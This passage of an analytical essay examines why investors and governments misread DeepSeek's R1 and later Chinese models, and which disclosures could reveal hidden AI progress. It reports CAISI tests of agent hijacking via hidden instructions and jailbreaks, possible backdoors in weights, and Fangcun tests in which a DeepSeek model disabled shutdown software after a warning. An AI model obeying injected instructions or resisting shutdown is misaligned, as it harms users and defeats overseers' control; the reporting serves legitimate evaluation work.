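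Different companies lost the most, though. Taboga found that Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while two Chinese developers of competing models, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, and Moonshot had not claimed that K3 was unusually cheap to train. Taboga concluded that investors had treated R1 as news about how many chips AI would need, and K3 as news that one more company was selling models near the frontier.

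Chipmakers' shares still fell in July 2026, but K3 was not the only possible cause. Shares of the memory-chip maker Micron had already dropped sharply from their June record, Google was reportedly delaying an important model, and American attacks on Iran were pushing up the price of oil. It is clearer that investors reacted faster, within about a day for K3 compared with four trading days for R1.

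## Why were governments surprised by published work?

Officials in Washington reacted to DeepSeek in the same week as investors, though most of what alarmed them had been public for a month or more. Their surprise is harder to excuse than that of investors, because the US government pays intelligence agencies to warn it about foreign technology. The public evidence suggests that the agencies were weakest at interpreting DeepSeek's work and passing that interpretation to decision-makers. Outsiders can't be sure, because the agencies keep what they knew secret.

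### The first days

On 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, told reporters at her first briefing that the National Security Council was "looking into" DeepSeek, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*. She said that President Trump saw the release as a "wake-up call" for American AI companies, and that the Biden administration had "sat on its hands". But Biden had imposed the chip controls. Trump took office on the day R1 came out, so his staff had an obvious reason to present the surprise as his predecessor's failure.

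Members of Congress mostly asked whether DeepSeek's claims were true. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) collected their first statements. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says". John Cornyn repeated a suggestion that "China may be lying", though he also thought DeepSeek might have found a method that needed fewer chips and less electricity. Ted Cruz blamed Biden's AI policies. Anyone with suitable hardware could have answered Warner's question by testing R1, and people had been doing so for a week. Cornyn's doubt about the cost was harder to settle, but the numbers needed to check it had been public since December.

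Outside the United States, governments reacted mainly to the app. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, and Taiwan and Australia barred government bodies from using its products within days. These decisions concerned privacy and security, and regulators could make them without judging how good R1 was. The Chinese government already knew about the company. On 20 January, the day R1 was released, Liang Wenfeng attended a meeting that Premier Li Qiang held with experts and business leaders.

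### Collection, analysis and being heard

People who study intelligence failures usually distinguish three kinds. An agency may fail to collect the information it needs, it may have the information but analyse it incorrectly, or its analysts may reach the right conclusion but fail to persuade decision-makers. Each kind needs a different remedy, so hiring more spies or better analysts will not help if decision-makers don't read the reports.

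Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the best-known account of how a government can miss a warning it already has. She found that American officials had plenty of information pointing to a Japanese attack in 1941, but these signals were mixed with a much larger amount of noise, meaning information that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. The signals looked obvious afterwards because people then knew what to look for.

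DeepSeek itself published many of the signs that a strong reasoning model was coming. Any agency could read the V2 and V3 papers and try the November preview. It would have needed secret sources to learn how many chips DeepSeek had, how the company was training R1 and when it planned to release the model. Those facts would have made a forecast more precise, but an analyst could have expected such a model without them.

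*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, lists signs that U.S. intelligence agencies could have noticed. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek since 2023, describing its ambition to build human-level AI, its space in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district and its 1,950-square-metre office. The writer also suggests watching Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, which offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan ($34.2 million) a year towards computing. That would pay for about six training runs of V3's size at $2 per GPU-hour, but the article gives no evidence that DeepSeek received any of the money.

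Most of these are poor signals, because many Chinese companies had large ambitions, new offices and help from their city. How much a sign should change a forecast depends on how much more common it is among companies that will succeed:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the sign if the company will succeed ÷ chance of the sign if it won't)

As a made-up example, suppose an analyst gave a company a 10% chance of matching o1 soon. If 80% of the companies that succeed and 60% of those that fail are in a city with generous subsidies, learning that the company is in such a city raises its chance to only 13%. If 60% of the successes and 4% of the failures had released a public preview close to o1-preview, learning that the company had released one raises its chance to about 63%. The Cipher Brief's writer does not mention DeepSeek's preview.

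The writer concedes that it is hard to know what the agencies had found, because much of their work is classified. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024, so at least a few people in government had noticed the company. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations still said they were surprised, and the writer infers that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. But officials would also have been surprised if an accurate warning had never reached them, and they might have claimed surprise to avoid admitting that they had ignored one.

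Chip Usher directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that campaigns for more government attention to foreign technology. In The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, he said he had not seen the secret reporting but would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough. He also said DeepSeek had used about 50,000 H800s for its model. The V3 report gives 2,048 H800s, and 50,000 was a disputed estimate of the company's whole fleet. Usher had the time and motive to follow DeepSeek closely, but he still got an important published number wrong. This was a failure of analysis that collecting more information would not have prevented.

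Officials had also received a warning. Katrina Mulligan, who works with government agencies for OpenAI, told a conference in June 2025 that the company had briefed senior officials before releasing its first reasoning model, o1-preview. According to The Washington Times (2025), those briefed included members of the National Security Council and Department of Energy staff, and OpenAI told them it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 appeared a little over four months after o1-preview. Mulligan said OpenAI had not expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese.

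OpenAI's forecast was roughly right about the timing but wrong about the country. An official who remembered the briefing and saw DeepSeek's preview in November could have connected the two. Mulligan was speaking after the event, and her company had an interest in appearing to have kept the government well informed, but hers is the most specific public account of what officials were told.

### Would more technical staff have helped?

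In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), prepared for a House Science subcommittee hearing on 8 April, Fist, of the Institute for Progress, pointed out that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. He thought the problem was "a lack of institutional technical capability", which had left Washington with only DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do.

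Fist proposed a permanent team that could:

- predict what unreleased models would be able to do from papers, code and earlier weights
- interpret the specifications of foreign chips
- combine what the intelligence agencies and American AI companies knew
- forecast the consequences for security, especially in cyberattacks and biology
- advise on the technical limits in export controls

He suggested placing it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, because NIST could hire flexibly and pay relatively well.

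Such a team could have answered the senators' first questions in days. It could have run R1 and checked V3's cost with the arithmetic Epoch AI used. But private specialists already had these skills, and V3's efficiency still surprised Lambert, and the reaction to R1 surprised Thompson. With such a team, the government would probably have been surprised in December instead of late January, and less severely. The team's warning would also have reached an administration with only a few weeks left in office.

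Fist compared the median age of federal scientists and engineers, over 45, with 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on the Apollo programme. This is a weak supporting argument because it compares an entire workforce with two exceptional projects. He also observed that the people who build the most capable models work almost entirely outside government, which is a better argument.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the full committee, used the hearing to criticise the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies. TechTarget reported that she was concerned about further substantial cuts at the National Science Foundation and at NIST, where Fist wanted to put his team.

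Preconceptions may have mattered as much as staffing, because someone convinced that Chinese companies only copy may never ask for an estimate of a training run, even if an engineer is available to correct it. Gregory Allen of CSIS, another witness, told the subcommittee that DeepSeek "did not come out of nowhere" and traced its strengths to High-Flyer's trading business. According to Akin's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025), the witnesses cautioned against dismissing China's progress as imitation.

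### The Huawei phone of 2023

Fist and Usher both compared DeepSeek's release with that of the Mate 60 Pro, the Huawei phone that alarmed Washington in 2023. Huawei began selling it while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the phone's main chip with a 7-nanometre process. Generations of chipmaking are named this way, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones, and American export rules were meant to keep Chinese manufacturers from reaching this one. Fist said the phone revealed a "blind spot" in Washington's understanding of Chinese manufacturing.

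Specialists had a warning in this case too. The earlier SMIC chip that Thompson wrote about was also a 7-nanometre chip, and the analysis firm TechInsights had found it in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022. Specialists therefore knew about the Chinese capability behind Huawei's chip about a year before a consumer product made it famous. For DeepSeek's reasoning model they had about two months' notice, counting from the preview.

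Huawei said almost nothing about its chip, and outsiders identified the manufacturing process by taking the phone apart. DeepSeek, by contrast, published papers and weights, yet outsiders were left with similar gaps. The phone proved that SMIC could make the chip, but outsiders still didn't know how many it could make or how much each one cost. After R1, they knew that DeepSeek could build a reasoning model, but not what the whole effort had cost or how many chips the company had.

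Lawmakers have also cited an older case, involving Huawei, in which the warning was explicit. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalled that the House Intelligence Committee had warned in 2012 that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to pay for its removal. The warning went unheeded, which neither spies nor engineers would have fixed.

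The comparison is less exact for AI because network equipment usually depends on its maker for updates, while a company can run R1's weights on its own computers without any connection to DeepSeek. The closer parallel would be a hidden instruction in the weights, and Fist warned that nobody has a good way to detect one.

### One figure, two export policies

V3's $5.6 million figure was the rental cost of one training run on chips that Nvidia had sold legally. Some people mistook it for the whole price of a rival to o1 and concluded that restricting chips was pointless, because almost any company could obtain enough of them. Others made the same mistake but thought the price impossible. They concluded that DeepSeek must be hiding chips, so the government should tighten the rules and catch smugglers. People who read the figure correctly had no reason to draw either conclusion from it.

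The figure was still disputed in September 2026, when the FBI and two other American security agencies said in a joint advisory that it did not account for the true cost of data DeepSeek had obtained by distilling American models. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies alleged that DeepSeek had used such data to help train both V3 and R1, and that six Chinese companies had together extracted "billions of tokens". DeepSeek had never said that the figure included data. The missing cost may also be small. Ten billion tokens at o1's price would cost $600,000, about a tenth of the figure, though the data could have been worth far more than that to DeepSeek.

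The claim that restrictions push engineers to find other solutions was a stronger argument against the controls than the cost of V3. Mike Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, made the point to The Washington Times by saying that "engineers are going to engineer". V3 is some evidence for the claim, since DeepSeek designed parts of its training system around the H800's slow links. Axios reported the suggestion that withholding technology might be speeding up China's progress.

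Whether the controls backfired depends on how much efficiency they produced. In simplified form,

useful computing = chip capacity × efficiency

If the controls cut a company's chip capacity to a quarter and the pressure doubled its efficiency, it would have half as much useful computing as it would have had without them. The controls would backfire only if the pressure raised efficiency more than fourfold. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could adopt them and regain their fourfold advantage. The critics have a stronger argument about the longer term. If the controls create guaranteed customers for Chinese chipmakers, China may eventually stop needing Nvidia, and Huawei's phone suggests how that could begin.

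Fist made the best case for keeping the controls. He called them the main, and perhaps the only, obstacle to China's reaching parity in AI. He quoted Liang, who had said in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was never money but "the embargo on high-end chips". Liang said this six months before the argument began and had nothing to gain by flattering American policy. Fist could also argue that if DeepSeek succeeded with H800s, which Nvidia sold legally through a gap in the rules, the gap should be closed. He thought V3 was impressively efficient but close to the industry's usual cost trend.

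Supporters of the controls can explain almost any outcome this way, treating Chinese successes as evidence of loopholes and Chinese failures as evidence that the rules work. To test the policy, they would need to say in advance what would count against it. One possible measure is how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones, which should grow if the controls are working. Fist estimated in April 2025 that V3 was about eight months behind, and a year later American government testers gave about the same figure for DeepSeek's best model. The two estimates used different methods, so the match may be a coincidence. The controls also changed in between, when the government first restricted the H20 and then allowed it again. If the lag did stay the same, that is evidence against both the prediction that the controls would collapse and the prediction that they would set China back.

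### Testing the next models

The government built part of what Fist had asked for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST, took over from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. That July, Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models. In a letter on 1 August, seven Republican senators asked the commerce secretary how he would use CAISI. They also asked him to look for hidden backdoors in R1 and for evidence that Chinese models sent American data to the Chinese military (Office of Senator Young, 2025).

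CAISI became much quicker at publishing its tests:

| Model | Released | CAISI's evaluation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 | Less than a month |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Less than a month |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, with the UK's AI Security Institute | 7 days |

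The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted the Commerce Department to go further and publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Its proposal appears in Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

In September 2025, CAISI compared R1, an updated R1 and a newer DeepSeek model, V3.1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek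 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The developer Eric Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI's report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. This is a fair criticism of Lutnick's presentation, and it means CAISI had not found what the senators were most worried about. But a model that is easy to hijack is dangerous to its users even if nobody made it that way deliberately. The jailbreak result matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing requests.

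CAISI also reported that an American model performed similarly to DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use on average. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that CAISI paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to match their performance. The comparison is reasonable for a buyer, who cares about results and price, but it reveals little about training costs.

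The evaluation of V4 Pro is the most useful for judging a developer's own claims. DeepSeek reported that V4 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

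To combine nine benchmarks in one number, CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then put ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solved half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

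The eight-month lag depends on the choice of tests. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one of the two in natural science. It fell behind mainly on cybersecurity, software engineering and abstract puzzles, where it scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%. CAISI weighted its five domains equally, and giving mathematics more weight could have produced a much shorter lag. Two of the nine benchmarks were private, which made it harder for developers to train for them but also prevents outsiders from checking the results. CAISI also reported that V4 cost less to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests that the testers were not simply looking for bad news about China.

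In June 2026, reports emerged that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing. Senator Ted Budd, one of the seven who had written the year before, asked the White House to let the work continue. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) also describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July, but by November the centre was no longer publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then it had a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

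Published tests did not prevent every surprise, even while they continued. In November 2025, CAISI named Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. Eight months later, Moonshot's next major model, K3, surprised Silicon Valley, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). CAISI had publicly singled out the right company, but K2 Thinking still trailed the American models and gave little reason to expect K3 to come so close to them.

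Chinese groups have begun to publish their own tests. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was coming, and in 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) followed in November. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for that evaluation but could not revise or veto the findings.

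Fangcun tested how a model behaves, which does not tell a government how soon a Chinese developer will catch up. The American agencies may still be measuring that in classified tests, but lawmakers without clearance, investors and the public cannot see the results. After another surprise, outsiders again could not tell whether the agencies had missed the signs or officials had ignored them.

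## What would outsiders see of a developer that publishes less?

DeepSeek provided a partial answer in 2025. It kept publishing papers about models it had already released but disclosed almost nothing about its next model, which outsiders called R2 and expected within months. They had to judge it mostly from rumours.

### The wait for R2

In the spring of 2025 a detailed description of R2 spread from Chinese media to the technology press. BGR, an American gadget site, passed it on as "the word on the street". R2 would have 1.2 trillion parameters and use 78 billion of them for each token. It would be 97.3% cheaper to train than GPT-4, and would cost customers $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. Ammon News, in *China's DeepSeek ups AI stakes as R2 rumours fly fast*, expected the release "this week" and reported that R2 would be 97.3% cheaper than GPT-4o and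 that DeepSeek had trained it entirely on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips.

The two sites attached the same percentage to different things. GPT-4o's output price at the time was $10 per million tokens, and the rumoured $0.27 was 97.3% lower, so the figure probably began as a comparison of prices and became a training cost as people repeated it. Commentators had confused R1's price with its training cost in the same way in January. The rumoured size and price were also hard to reconcile. A model with 78 billion active parameters needs about twice as much arithmetic per token as R1, yet the rumoured output price was an eighth of R1's, so DeepSeek would have had to cut its price per operation about seventeenfold. Anyone could have made this check with R1's published numbers and found a reason to doubt the rumour, though not a better estimate.

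On 13 August Gizmochina (2025) reported that R2 was imminent, based on an answer from DeepSeek's own chatbot. A language model learns from text written before its training ended, so it normally has no information about its developer's plans, but it may still produce a plausible date. The next day the Financial Times gave a very different account, citing three people familiar with the matter. *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) summarises that account, in which persistent technical problems with Huawei's chips were the main reason DeepSeek had missed a planned launch in May. DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that Chinese regulators had encouraged the switch to Huawei, and that DeepSeek could not complete a training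 run even with Huawei engineers on site.

| What outsiders expected in 2025 | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|
| R2 in April, May or August | Released no R2 that year; its next large model, V4, came in April 2026 |
| 1.2 trillion parameters | Kept V3's size in the models it released that year |
| A separate successor to R1 | Combined reasoning and ordinary chat in one model, V3.1 |
| Training entirely on Huawei chips | Reportedly tried, failed and returned to Nvidia |

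The Financial Times report has held up best. DePue later tested V4 and found starting values that a Blackwell chip had generated, which is consistent with DeepSeek having gone back to Nvidia for training. But outsiders don't know whether the abandoned R2 became V4, so this support is only indirect.

Outsiders' predictions improved as V4's release approached. Gizchina's *DeepSeek V4 Expected to Launch in Late April with Massive Parameter Scale* noted that V4 had already missed two target dates, but the model did appear in April. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relayed a report that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting parts of the model for chips from Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon. By then people at those chipmakers probably knew the schedule, which would have made leaks more likely and more accurate.

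Epoch AI estimated R1's training cost to within a factor of about five because it could start from DeepSeek's papers. For R2, nobody outside DeepSeek had a token count, a GPU-hour count or the weights, so they could not begin the calculation.

### Which signals pointed to R1?

The table ranks the kinds of public signal by how much each would have helped someone forecast R1 before 20 January 2025. The order is a judgement based on the evidence from 2024.

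| Rank | Signal | What an outsider could learn about R1 | Available from | Does a closed developer give it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Products | DeepSeek had a working reasoning model that did better when it wrote more | November 2024 | Yes, at a time of its choosing |
| 2 | Benchmark scores | DeepSeek was closing on OpenAI in mathematics | February to November 2024 | Yes for released models, selectively for others |
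| 3 | Papers | The RL algorithm and the sparse design, along with some misleading advice about reward models | January to December 2024 | Seldom on training methods |
| 4 | Weights | The strength and size of the model under R1 | December 2024 | No |
| 5 | Chips | DeepSeek used A100s and H800s, but not how many it had | January 2024 | Partly, for example in company accounts |
| 6 | Hiring and author lists | The RL researchers had stayed and moved to larger models | February to June 2024 | Job advertisements, but few author lists |
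| 7 | Prices | DeepSeek could run its models cheaply | May 2024 | Yes |

The order would be very different for someone estimating R1's cost. The preview and benchmark scores didn't help with that, while Epoch AI took nearly every number it used from the papers and weights. Products also affected the public in a way papers did not. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* observed that six months earlier few people in the West, apart from "obsessive AI professionals", had heard of DeepSeek.

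A closed developer still has to sell something, so outsiders can see its products, scores and prices. They can judge how good a released model is about as well as they could judge R1. But without papers and weights they can't check what it cost, and they learn about a model only when the company decides to show it. DeepSeek put its preview online 61 days before R1. A company that shows nothing until launch could hide its progress for longer, and the delay matters more if progress is speeding up:

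hidden progress = months a model stays private × current pace ÷ earlier pace

If a company keeps a model private for two months and its pace hasn't changed, outsiders are two months behind. If it keeps a model private for three months while working at 1.9 times its old pace, they are behind by 5.7 months of progress at the old pace. Someone who extrapolated from released models wouldn't notice the delay or the change of pace until later.

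### What Anthropic's figures cover

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published the first edition of an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 the model does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", in 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

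Anthropic built the index from its own Slack messages and other work records, and had its own models do the rating. Outsiders can't see the records, so they can't reproduce the index. The label is also easy to misread. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the chatbot drives the work, and a reader could miss that a person still supervises it. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was easy to misread too.

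The index doesn't measure speed either. A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, gives the effect of accelerating part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of the work that goes faster and s is how many times faster it goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would work only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. This is a rough limit, because a share of work records may not be a share of time. Anthropic has also reported an eightfold rise in code, and Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, tried to convert that into a gain in researchers' productivity. He noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

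METR, which tests AI models, then got a much closer look, working with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in one score, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase,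 Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Claude's 26% could not produce a doubling under Amdahl's law, so most of the gain must come from work that people do with Claude's help, as Anthropic's staff told METR. In quick Slack polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had estimated, with low confidence, that an earlier model, Mythos, made staff only about 1.55 times as fast.

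Three of the models in METR's data were not public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Including them changed the result. The technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, which is somewhat lower than METR's estimate but well inside its interval, so the gap could be noise.

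An acceleration of this kind would also make the calculations that worked on V3 inaccurate. They were based on the computing needed for a given ability falling about threefold a year. If algorithms improved twice as fast, it would fall ninefold a year, and an outsider using the old rate would overestimate the computing used for a model trained a year later by a factor of three.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

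OpenAI disclosed a different kind of evidence about a hidden model. In September 2026 it announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 open math problems but did not list them, and some mathematicians complained that they could not check the claim. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. It estimated that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

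Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. They found a sign error almost at once, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Lean can't show that a result is new or important. But these manuscripts are stronger evidence of ability than anything in Anthropic's index, because nobody has to trust its ratings.

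The manuscripts contain much less information about how the model works. OpenAI did not name the model and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that claims that a single agent had solved a problem in one attempt should be considered "unverified" until others could use the model. Engadget wrote that OpenAI's new mathematics advisory group had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia reported that the group had not endorsed them.

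Published results can also give early notice of a product. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited ten results to an internal version of Astra, "our next major model". OpenAI began releasing Astra in September. The paper also said that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price of an existing model, Sol. That figure excludes the cost of training Astra.

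### Which disclosures would have helped with R1?

By late 2026, companies and researchers had proposed several ways to make hidden work more visible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that each company report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The newsletter post *Measuring AI R&D Automation* summarises a research paper whose 14 proposed metrics include how researchers spend their time and cases in which AI systems subvert their instructions. The post also points out that existing benchmarks don't measure how much research companies have automated.

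Another proposal uses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

loss = −average of ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on limits and not pass each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve. He also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

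Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. V3 and R1 share a pretrained model and so have the same pretraining loss, although R1 was far better at mathematics. Someone watching only DeepSeek's loss curve would therefore have seen an improvement with V3 but no change when R1 came out in January.

The most intrusive proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems comparable to what its own risk assessors have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, does not, and Anthropic may remove only narrow categories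 of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

These terms are stricter on the company than those of METR's separate study of Anthropic's pace. In that study, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster.

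The table matches each kind of disclosure with a mistake people made about R1.

| Disclosure | Mistake it could have prevented | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| How a company divides its computing, with a total | Taking $5.6 million for DeepSeek's whole spending | How good R1 was |
| Computing used for each published result | Epoch AI's guess that R1-Zero wrote 98 times as many answers as it did | The experiments before the result |
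| Evaluators with access like that of staff | The claim of 50,000 H100s, and doubts about the reported hours | Facts the company may redact |
| Pretraining loss | Underrating V3 in December | R1 |
| Share of research done by AI | None of the main ones | Chips, cost and timing |

The second row is close to what a panel of mathematicians asked of AI companies. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel urged them to publish results promptly and disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. DeepSeek took eight months to publish the computing used for R1, and OpenAI followed the panel's request only in part.

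Reports would also have to be frequent. The final RL runs for R1-Zero and R1 took 278 hours, less than twelve days, so a company reporting every three months could have trained and released R1 between two reports. An evaluator working inside DeepSeek might have known about R1 only a few weeks before its release. None of these arrangements would have bound DeepSeek, because they are voluntary commitments by American companies.

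### How far does the R1 case carry over?

R1 is one case, and people study it because it surprised them. Nobody writes much about the releases that outsiders judged correctly, so the case can't show how often they are wrong. Their errors about R1 also had no consistent direction that later analysts could correct for. Outsiders were slow to expect a Chinese rival to o1, but some of them then overestimated the computing behind R1 and the number of H100s DeepSeek had.

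R1 also has little to do with AI systems that speed up research. DeepSeek did use an earlier model to help write tests, but people designed the experiments, and nothing in the R1 paper suggests that AI had changed the company's pace. The case is therefore good evidence about judging a developer's costs, chips and capability from outside, but it provides almost no evidence about detecting automated research. The Anthropic assessment is more relevant to that question, though it too covers a single company. The index it relies on may overstate progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that progress in the baseline years could have been unusually slow.

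The objection that better use of public information would have been enough is harder to answer, because for R1 it mostly would have been. Trying the preview, reading the caveat in the V3 paper and repeating Epoch AI's arithmetic would have corrected most of the mistakes that mattered, without a new rule. Public evidence has helped with closed developers too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR judged the company's evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had surveyed too few people and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

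Mowshowitz made a version of this objection about METR's later findings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he called the acceleration obvious and was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, had not expected it. Yet Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who follows the subject closely, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also conceded that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

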